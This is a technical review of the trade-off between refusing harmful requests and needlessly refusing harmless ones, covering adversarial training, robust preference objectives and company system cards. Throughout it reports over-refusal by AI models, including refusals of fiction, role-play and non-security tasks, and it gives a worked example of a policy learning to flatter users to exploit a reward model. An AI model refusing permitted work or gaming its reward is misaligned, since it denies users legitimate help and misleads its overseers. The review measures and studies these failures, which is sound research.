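They tested continuous adversarial training (CAT), an earlier method of this kind, and their own version, distributional adversarial training (DAT), which adds a wider variety of harmful prompts. Both lowered Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmless requests in XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4%, but DAT protected the model much better. Under at least one of five attacks, the model trained with CAT gave a harmful answer to 88% of harmful requests, compared with 36% for the model trained with DAT.

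Hu and colleagues also varied λ and the number of adversarial steps. DAT was still about as robust as earlier methods against the strongest of the five attacks under settings that brought XSTest compliance close to the original model's.

*CHASE* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained model's refusals of harmless requests were concentrated in fiction, role-play and games, which were also common framings in the attacks used for training. The trigger account would predict this, with the adversary's framings acting as the triggers.

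### Harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability

The table shows how the three measures changed after training, in percent:

| Training and model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | 100 → 88 | 34 → 54 | 63.8 → 63.7 |
| DAT, Llama 3 8B | 100 → 36 | 34 → 54 | 63.8 → 63.9 |
| DAT, Qwen2.5 14B | 100 → 18 | 25 → 54 | 78.9 → 77.3 |
| GOAL, Llama 2 7B | 4 → 4 | 20 → 5 | 46.8 → 46.8 |
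| GOAL, Gemma 7B | 10 → 3 | 30 → 8 | 50.6 → 50.6 |
| Deep Refusal, Llama 3 8B | 48 → 22 | 5 → 48 | 64.9 → 72.6 |
| Circuit Breaker, Llama 3 8B | 48 → 16 | 5 → 4 | 64.9 → 63.5 |
| ABS-Align, Llama 3 8B | 48 → 18 | 5 → 1 | 64.9 → 67.3 |
| ABS-Align, Gemma 2 2B | 42 → 13 | 2 → 4 | 60.3 → 58.0 |

Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that a model refuses. The CAT and DAT rows, from Hu and colleagues, count a harmful request as answered if any of the five attacks worked. The GOAL rows come from Chen and colleagues and use JailbreakBench. General ability in these rows is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last four rows come from *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026). They average harmful compliance over ten kinds of attack and measure general ability with HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

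Only changes within a row are comparable. The first two rows and the Deep Refusal row all start from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its over-refusal rate before training is 34% in one paper and 5% in the other. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the table and probably comes from different scoring. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also used only 100 of the 250 prompts.

General ability barely changed in the adversarial training rows, even where over-refusal rose by 20 to 28 points. Multiple-choice questions seldom sound dangerous, so a developer who checks only MMLU will miss most over-refusal.

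ABS-Align is the clearest recent case in which safety improved with little or no increase in over-refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found the neurons most responsible for refusals, then switched them off in stages while training the model with DPO, so that other parts of the network had to learn to refuse. Afterwards they restored the neurons. Over-refusal fell on two of their four models, stayed the same on one and rose from 2% to 4% on the fourth.

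But the model was trained on 150 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested on the remaining 100, which are very similar. Circuit Breaker, the rival method with a low rate, also has XSTest prompts in its standard training data. When *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained Circuit Breaker models without those prompts, XSTest compliance fell slightly for Llama and drastically for Mistral. The test set is also small enough that a change of two points represents only two prompts.

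Two other papers report lower over-refusal than conventional safety training. In *AdvChain* (2025), reasoning models trained on examples of hesitation followed by self-correction refused fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained ones, and their mathematics and coding scores stayed within about two points of the original models'. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, DPO after supervised training reduced false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful request. However, 94% to 95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa. DPO only rewards making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so it did little to encourage good Hausa.

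Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The models also differ in data, size and training method. A poorly trained model can both refuse more harmless requests and comply with more harmful ones, which would hide a trade-off that exists within each model.

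### The objective, the data and the labels

A robust objective, narrow data and crude labels can all cause over-refusal, and most experiments change more than one of them. An ablation by Hu and colleagues comes closest to separating the first two. They trained Llama 3 8B on DAT's varied harmful prompts without the adversarial changes to the embeddings, and XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. With those changes included, it fell to 46.4%. This suggests that about 12 points of the loss come from ordinary refusal training on those prompts and about 7 from the worst-case objective, but it is one comparison on one model, and the split would probably change with a different λ.

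More variety in the harmful prompts did not make over-refusal worse. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of different prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, harmful compliance under the strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. A lack of variety in the harmless prompts seems to matter more. Both Xue and colleagues' 248 examples and Chen and colleagues' 100 risky-sounding prompts greatly reduced over-refusal on other prompts, with little or no loss of safety. Much of the damage therefore comes from estimation error, which better-chosen data can reduce. A conflict between safety and helpfulness remains when people with good and bad intentions send exactly the same words.

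Crude labels cause a different problem, because they don't record how likely a request is to be harmful. If the threshold for refusal is a 1% chance of harm, a request that is harmful 3% of the time gets the same "refuse" label as one that is always harmful. The model then learns to refuse whatever resembles the first request, including many prompts well below the threshold. Rules based on surface features have a similar flaw, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that defences with rule-based checks were the most prone to over-refusal. More detailed feedback may help. *QA-LIGN* (2025) replaces a single verdict with answers to separate questions about each response. On one benchmark, a model trained this way had a false refusal rate about 90% lower than the 6.5% rate of a model trained with DPO for eight times as many steps. However, it gave in to 52% of attacks, compared with 43% for the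 DPO model.

Robust preference objectives can raise or lower refusal rates. In safety data the preferred response is often a refusal. A hedge on the labels, such as DPO-PRO or TPO's label radius, shrinks the margin in favour of that refusal, so it might reduce both over-refusal and safety. KL DPO instead gives more weight to comparisons the model fits badly, which in safety data would often involve harmful requests it still tends to answer, so it would increase refusals.

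The results in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) fit the first half of this prediction. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on safety comparisons with several losses and used a safety classifier to judge the responses. Conservative DPO, which shrinks the margin, left 37.9% of responses harmful, compared with 26.6% for plain DPO. The losses that encourage larger margins, rDPO and Dr. DPO, left 6.6% and 4.4%. The researchers' own method, ShaPO, which guards against small changes to the model's weights, left 2.8%. But they did not test harmless requests. They infer from ShaPO's win rate that it is not overly conservative, even though that win rate measures safety.

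No published study appears to have measured how the radius of a robust preference objective affects how often a language model refuses harmless requests. Hu and colleagues come close, but they varied the KL weight and the number of adversarial steps and left the radius infinite. The robust DPO objective in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* has an explicit radius, so it would suit such an experiment. The experiment would need to measure refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately, because a combined safety score can fall when the model refuses more harmless requests, complies with more harmful ones, or both.

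## Choosing the size of the hedge

Choosing the size of a hedge usually means setting a radius, which should roughly match how far users' preferences will move from those in the training data. Nobody can measure that distance in advance, but several large studies show how much preferences differ between people and how fast they change.

### How far preferences move

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the models' responses. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of these people in September 2025, almost two years later.

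Some of the disagreement between people is inconsistency within each person. The returning participants talked with four models at a time, then rated each on a sliding scale and ranked all four. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 78% of pairs in the same order. If their errors were independent, each method would get about 12% of pairs wrong. This inconsistency is label noise, which should be handled with a correction like rDPO's rather than a wider hedge.

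Preferences also differ by region. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Part of this may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. People within one country disagree as well. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice out of four just 45% of the time.

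In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their choices varied widely in every country. The answers that 21 language models gave to the same prompts in English matched only 41% of people's preferences.

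An ordinary preference dataset misses much of this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time. Labelers can't choose a response they aren't shown, so a radius estimated from such data is likely to be too small. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

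Variety among users is not a preference shift in itself, but it shows how far preferences could move if the mix of users changed. The returning PRISM participants give a more direct measure of drift. When they saw the description of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance. Their use of language models changed far more. The table converts these changes into radii:

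| Change from 2023 to 2025 | Before | After | Total variation radius | Chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting personalized guidance | 42.2% | 49.8% | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| A 70% preference, if the other 8% of people all turned against it | 70% | 62% | 0.08 | 0.030 |
| Share using language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% | 0.27 | 1.45 |

The first two changes fit within the range of radii that Kim and colleagues tried in their main test of DPO-PRO, 0.008 to 0.1, but the third is far outside it. If daily users ask for different things than occasional users do, the change in who uses the models matters much more than the change in anyone's tastes, and a hedge on the labels alone would not cover it. These figures may also understate the drift in tastes, because people tend to agree with their own earlier statements, and 47% of the participants edited theirs when given the chance.

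*PRISM-X* also tested an unhedged model under this drift. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with plain DPO on the 2023 preferences, and the 2025 participants rated it 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale. The advantage was about as large on emotional wellbeing, a topic missing from the training data. Adapting the model to each individual added only another 1.5 points. Much of plain DPO's advantage came from longer responses. The participants had also supplied the training data, so the test is weak evidence about new users.

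### Covering the true distribution

The textbook method makes the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. It needs only the training data, a measure of distance and a confidence level.

DPO-PRO's chi-squared radius can be calculated from the number of votes on each pair. If $n$ labelers vote independently, the chi-squared distance between the observed and true shares is $1/n$ on average, and below about $3.84/n$ in 95% of samples. In Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. Ten votes on a pair give a 95% radius of 0.38, at which DPO-PRO treats every pair with less than 76% agreement as a tie. Covering 2,582 such pairs at once takes a radius of about 1.8, which raises that threshold to 90%. These figures use an approximation that is rough for ten votes, but a hedge of roughly this size would discard most of the preference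 information in the votes.

More votes shrink the radius, to 0.004 for a thousand, but it still covers only sampling error, not a change of users. The confidence level is also unrelated to how much quality the hedge gives up. In the ten-asset portfolio of Gotoh and colleagues, every conventional confidence level gave a far stronger hedge than choosing from their trade-off curve would.

An ambiguity set can also be too large because it is centred on a biased forecast and has to be wide to include the true distribution. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, October 2026) uses held-out outcomes to correct the bias first. For each outcome, the method computes the probability that the forecast gave to that value or anything lower. If the forecast is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If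 too many are above 0.9, the forecast gives too little probability to high values, and the method shifts it upwards. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the set, which changes the set's shape as well as its centre.

The radius then has to cover only the error that remains:

$$\varepsilon = \Delta\left[r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right].$$

Here Δ is the width of the range of possible outcomes, $r_n$ bounds the error in a correction fitted to $n$ held-out outcomes, $m$ is the number of simulated scenarios, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. To estimate $r_n$, Zhou and colleagues refit the correction on resampled data, take a high quantile of the largest change in the fitted curve, and add an allowance for smoothing. With 1,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.7% of Δ.

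Both terms shrink towards zero as data and scenarios accumulate. Refitting the original forecast doesn't guarantee this, because a model of the wrong form keeps some error however much data it gets, and the radius can't fall below that error. In a test on power outages in Indianapolis, the corrected sets gave lower and steadier regret than ordinary Wasserstein hedges over most of the period. In a simulation where the forecast was off by a simple shift, refitting eventually did about as well as the corrected sets.

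The method handles outcomes that are single numbers, not texts, and its guarantee assumes that the held-out data come from the same distribution as future outcomes. A simpler version would still be useful for preferences. If the rate of a preference is 70% in the training data but 61% in a sample of new users, the developer can move the target to 61% and hedge only the remaining uncertainty. This is better than drawing a set around 70% wide enough to include 61%.

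### Testing on held-out people

A developer who has comparisons from several populations, such as different countries or years, can also choose the radius by testing. The developer leaves out one population, trains models with a range of radii on the rest, and scores them on the one left out. After repeating this for each population, the developer keeps the radius with the highest average score or the one whose lowest score is highest.

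The held-out people need to differ from the people in the training data. If they come from the same population, choosing the size of the hedge by average quality may lead to no hedge, as it would have for Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio.

Small validation samples make the choice unreliable. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 10 to 100 PRISM participants choose one model for everyone, and smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that served the population worse. Averages can also hide worse results for some groups. Panels of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they chose worse for nonwhite participants.

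A radius can also work on the validation populations but fail on the next one. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) warns that, in investing, a radius tuned for average conditions can fail when the market changes. Guo trained a network to predict a separate radius for each day, meant to cover the next forecast error 90% of the time. Over 515 test days with 20 US stocks, the average radius was 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a single radius tuned on validation data. The daily radii gave a slightly lower annual return (26.3% against 27.5%) and a slightly better worst month.

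The predicted radius covered only 76% of the errors, well short of its target. A similar method for language models might use a wider radius for political questions than for arithmetic. But the network would need many examples of past preference shifts to learn such a rule, and very few datasets track the same preferences over time.

### Resampling the training data

The bootstrap of Gotoh and colleagues does not require a second population. It retrains the model on resampled data at each hedge strength and plots the mean reward against the variance. This variance combines the average variance within the resamples and the variation of the mean between them, so a strength that produces erratic models counts as risky. The developer then picks the point on the curve where reducing the variance further starts to lower the mean much more.

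Only the shape of the curve matters for this choice. In an inventory simulation where the true demand was known, the shape of the bootstrapped curve was nearly right with 50 data points and less accurate with 10.

For language models, the main obstacle is computation, since 25 resamples and six hedge strengths require 150 training runs. A developer could find the best strength on a small model and use it on a large one, but this is risky because Jian and Yang found that the same hedges had different effects on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Developers should also resample preference data by labeler instead of by individual comparison, because one person's votes all reflect that person's tastes. Even then, the resamples contain only people already in the dataset, so the curve can't show how well the model would serve anyone new.

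Gotoh and colleagues also review satisficing, in which the developer sets the lowest acceptable worst-case quality and chooses the largest radius that still achieves it. In the egg example with 80% agreement, a limit of 0.65 on the worst-case DPO loss allows a radius of about 0.15. The developer doesn't need a confidence level but has to justify the limit.

### Comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model

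A developer hedging against errors in the learned reward can estimate those errors directly. Wang and colleagues generate responses to a small pilot set of prompts with the initial policy and score them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model. They sum the absolute differences between the two scores over the responses to a prompt to get a first guess for δ.

The total of the raw differences can be large even when the two models agree on every comparison, for example if the stronger model scores every response two points higher. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt would remove this offset. The pilot also can't reveal errors that both models share, or errors on responses that the initial policy never writes.

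To deal with those unfamiliar responses, Wang and colleagues let the radius grow as the policy moves away from the reference model:

$$\delta(x)=\delta_0+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The pilot sets the base δ₀, and α sets how fast the radius grows. (This α has nothing to do with the confidence level above.) The justification is a standard inequality. If $h(y)$ is the size of the proxy's error on response $y$, then for every $\lambda>0$,

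$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

The last term depends only on the reference model, so the KL divergence is the only part of the bound that changes during training.

Suppose again that the reference model flatters the user once in 1,000 responses, and that the proxy overrates flattery by 3 points but is otherwise right. The proxy's average error on the reference model's responses is then 0.003. A policy at a KL divergence of 2 may flatter in up to 39% of its responses, which makes the average error 1.2. At a divergence of 5, these figures rise to 80% and 2.4. A pilot on the initial policy would therefore badly underestimate the error later in training. From a divergence of about 7, the policy can flatter every time. The error can't grow beyond that point, but the radius in the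 formula keeps growing.

The growing part of the radius can easily outweigh the fixed part. Wang and colleagues used a default fixed radius of 40 for a group of 16 responses. They set α = 10, and their best policy peaked at a KL divergence of 32, which would add about 320 to the radius. The KL divergence also rises when the policy adopts a new style that the reward model scores accurately, and the formula then widens the hedge unnecessarily. In an ablation, the growing radius still improved the regret-robust method, with α tuned on the stronger model's scores.

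### Using a belief instead of the worst case

All these methods still optimize for the worst distribution in the set, however unlikely it is. A developer with a rough estimate of how likely a shift is can use that estimate directly.

Suppose a share $q$ of people prefers response A, and this share will fall by $s$ with probability $w$ and otherwise stay the same. The average DPO loss is a straight line in the share, so only the expected share matters. The best target is therefore

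$$(1-w)\,q+w\,(q-s)=q-ws.$$

For the pair with $q=0.7$ and DPO-PRO's shift of $s=0.092$, the table compares this target with the worst-case target of 60.8%. The last two columns show the expected reduction in loss relative to no hedge:

| Probability of the fall | Best target | Margin | Gain from the best target | Gain from the worst-case target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 0.85 | 0 | −0.018 |
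| 10% | 69.1% | 0.80 | 0.0002 | −0.015 |
| 25% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 65.4% | 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| 100% | 60.8% | 0.44 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The worst-case target is the best choice only if the fall is certain, and it is worse than no hedge if the fall is less than 49% likely. A developer who thinks a fall is 10% likely should hardly hedge this pair.

If the share is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.092, the expected share is still 70% and the best hedge is zero. The worst-case target would lower the loss by 0.019 after a fall but raise it by 0.056 after a rise. On average the loss would be 0.018 higher, the same increase as if preferences had not changed. Since only one theme in the PRISM participants' stated preferences grew significantly in two years, a developer will often have no reason to think a particular pair's share is more likely to move in one direction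 than the other.

Single votes are an exception. One vote for A puts the recorded share at 100%, and the true share can only be lower, so some hedge is right even without a forecast of how tastes will change. The argument also assumes that the developer cares only about the average DPO loss. A developer who particularly wants to avoid bad outcomes can give the fall more weight than its actual probability, up to the full weight that a worst-case hedge gives it.

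The developer can apply this hedge without an adversary by replacing the recorded share with the expected one and training DPO on both verdicts in that proportion. The hard part is finding evidence for $w$ and $s$, since guessing a probability is no better than guessing a radius.

### Testing a hedge fairly

Tuning a hedge's radius on the same shift that will later test it can easily make the hedge look good. In the 70% example, a developer who knows that the test involves a fall to 60.8% will choose a radius of 0.04 and lower the loss by 0.019. A developer who guesses a radius of 0.16 lowers the loss by only 0.002 on the same test, and raises it by 0.070 if preferences stay at 70%. If preferences rise to 79.2%, even a radius of 0.04 raises the loss. Publishing only the first result would show how well the hedge works for a developer who already knows how preferences will change, and that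 developer would do better to train on the new preferences directly.

A fair test needs three separate populations: one for training, one for choosing the radius and one for the final score. Community Alignment would allow this because its annotators come from five countries. Researchers could train on three countries, tune on a fourth and test on the fifth, which gives 20 combinations. They should tune the unhedged model as much as the hedged one, and fix the radius before looking at data from the test country. A second test on later preferences, such as those collected in 2025 for PRISM-X, would show whether a hedge tuned on differences between countries also helps when preferences change over time.

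Researchers should publish results for every radius they tried, on both the nominal and the shifted data, over several training runs. Readers could then work out how likely the shift has to be for each radius to be worthwhile. This break-even probability is the price of robustness divided by the sum of that price and the gain under the shift. In the 70% example, it is 49% for a radius of 0.04 and 97% for a radius of 0.16. A developer who can't estimate the probability of a shift exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above 49%.

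People should judge the final test where possible. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o simulate each participant from a personal profile and compared its judgments with theirs. When GPT-4o read the participants' actual conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It broadly matched people's ranking of the four models, but it ranked the model trained on pooled preferences slightly above the personalized one, whereas people slightly preferred the personalized one. Many of the reported differences between hedged and unhedged models are as small as the difference between those two.

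## How AI companies set the balance between refusing and helping

No AI company appears to have disclosed training a released model with a robust preference objective, or choosing a radius for such an objective. Companies publish how often their models refuse harmless requests and how often they help with harmful ones. They also describe the written principles, classifiers and access rules they use to adjust the balance between refusing and helping, and sometimes explain why they changed it.

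### Refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 1, covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests and with harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response to a harmful request passed if it didn't help with the harm, so the model could pass by refusing or by steering the user towards something safer.

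The table shows the results converted to failure rates, in percent. The columns marked "with instructions" come from Claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt adds safety instructions to every conversation.

| Model | Helps with harmful request | Helps with harmful request, with instructions | Refuses harmless request | Refuses harmless request, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
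| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Given equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the instructions prevent about 14 harmful responses from Fable 5.1 for each harmless request they cause it to refuse. For Sonnet 5, they prevent fewer than three. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the instructions are worth having for Fable 5.1 if at least about one in 1,400 such requests is harmful.

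A few paragraphs of instructions can considerably shift a model's balance between refusing and helping without changing its weights. This is one reason not to infer a training objective from a refusal rate.

Some of the 5.33% may not be real failures. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal substances. In one case, the model declined to give the dose the user asked for but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use.

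The 0% in the table has a different problem. A test that no model fails can't show further improvement or hidden weaknesses. Harder prompts might give a very different result, as they did for the models in *FalseReject*.

A new model can also be more permissive with both harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported that the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6, while failures on harmful requests rose from 0.73% to 2.16%. Nearly all of that rise came from requests about illegal substances. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because Anthropic updates the tests between releases.

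Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) describes a similar pattern in agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless security tasks and dual-use ones (those that can serve attack or defence) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards of the released product.

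### Comparing companies

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The 91.5% figure is not comparable to Fable 5.1's 94.67% pass rate, because OpenAI's test uses jailbreaks on one subject, while Anthropic's covers 16 policy areas with mostly straightforward requests. Anthropic also counts safe answers as passes, whereas OpenAI's figure counts only refusals. Both figures are hard to interpret without a matching rate for harmless requests.

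In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave percentage-point changes from an earlier Gemini model instead of absolute rates, so readers could tell whether unjustified refusals had become more common, but not how common they were.

Companies also write their own policies on what counts as harmful, choose their own prompts and test different parts of the product. Even a shared benchmark can give conflicting results, as XSTest did for Llama 3 8B.

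*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the May 2026 audit of 21 models, adds a third refusal rate for that model, 4%, to the earlier 34% and 5%. It also tested how much the results depend on the judge by having two language models classify every response. The over-refusal rates they measured correlated at 0.99 across models and benchmarks, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. One judge found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts, and the other found 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with a disclaimer, which newer models give instead of a flat refusal.

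### Where 21 released models sit

The audit collected more than 7 million responses to four English-language benchmarks. These are some of its results on OR-Bench, in percent:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 0.5 |
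| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 13.8 |

These models don't all sit on one trade-off curve between needless refusals and harmful answers. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 make fewer needless refusals than Llama 3 and give more harmful answers, as a single curve would predict. But Qwen 2.5 32B does about as well as the best models on both measures, and Airavata does badly on both. Most of the others could apparently refuse less without giving more harmful answers. The toxic prompts in OR-Bench are direct requests, however, so Qwen's 0% rate of harmful answers doesn't show that it would resist a determined attacker.

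*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that model families keep a similar balance between refusing and helping from one generation to the next. The Llama figures only partly support this. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless prompts fell by two thirds on OR-Bench and by half on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, while harmful answers barely changed.

Needless refusals also affect some groups more than others, which a single refusal rate doesn't show. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Harmful answers can vary by group too. Airavata gave them to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with its overall rate of 4.2%.

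The audit includes only models with downloadable weights, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so it provides no outside check on the current systems of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### The cost of unhelpfulness in published rules

Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have in a document called Claude's constitution. According to the January 2026 version, an unhelpful answer has real drawbacks that are sometimes worth accepting, and it is never automatically safe. Its examples of excessive caution include citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence, lecturing, and refusing to engage with fiction.

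For borderline requests, the constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. It says that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

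This is close to the refusal threshold $b/(b+h)$, where $b$ is the harm done by refusing a harmless request and $h$ the harm done by answering a harmful one. A threshold of one in a million implies that $h$ is about a million times $b$, while a threshold above one half implies that a needless refusal is worse than a harmful answer. A single level of caution could not produce both thresholds, so a company that follows this reasoning has to vary its caution by subject.

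OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around the five values of faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. On this view, a needless refusal fails the user on the most basic value, even when it causes no other harm. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

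Neither company appears to have published numbers for $b$ or $h$. The rules explain why unhelpfulness matters but leave the relative weight of the two errors to training and the model's judgment.

### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training taught models which requests to answer and which to refuse. The new method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025), scores the response instead. Responses that break the safety policy are penalized, more heavily for more serious violations, and other responses are rewarded for being helpful. A model can then give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

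A partial answer changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose it costs a harmless user a fifth as much as a refusal would, and causes 1% of the harm of a full answer when the user has bad intentions. With $h=99b$, the expected costs are:

$$\text{refuse: } (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{answer fully: } 99\,p\,b, \qquad \text{answer partly: } 0.2\,(1-p)\,b + 0.99\,p\,b.$$

The partial answer is best when the probability of harm, $p$, is between 0.2% and 45%. Without that option, the model should refuse every request with $p$ above 1%. Allowing partial answers means that most of the requests it would have refused get some help.

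The result depends on how well the model separates safe details from dangerous ones. If the partial answer causes 10% of the harm instead of 1%, the upper limit falls from 45% to 7.5%. Fable 5.1's response about injections shows how hard this is to judge, because a strict grader may count advice that protects a drug user as operational detail.

### Classifiers for a few dangerous subjects

A company can also leave the main model fairly permissive and use a separate classifier to detect specific dangers. This limits the caution to a few subjects, so precautions against biological weapons needn't affect how the model answers requests for recipes.

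Such classifiers now cause fewer refusals and use less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's early system raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later design, which used about a fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier that reads the whole exchange. OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers (some of which read the model's internal activations) and later reviews for abuse.

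Wider protection can still block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The model's system card described over-refusal as very low, which was fair because the over-refusal test measures the model without its classifiers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the session figure includes justified interventions and a session can contain many requests. But a user who reads only the over-refusal rate may expect fewer interruptions than occur.

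When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. This makes a false alarm less harmful. If the weaker answer loses a tenth as much as a refusal, the best threshold for intervening falls from 1% to 0.1%. A fallback therefore justifies more frequent intervention, as long as the weaker model can't do the same damage.

The fallback still measurably lowers performance. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites a footnote in Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of safeguards against cyberattacks. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The two versions share the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well.

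Outside tests of Fable 5 found larger effects on technical subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some science tasks. Vals AI published one score that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. These tests contain far more specialist questions than ordinary use, so their rates are compatible with a session average below 5%, though they may be closer to a biologist's everyday experience.

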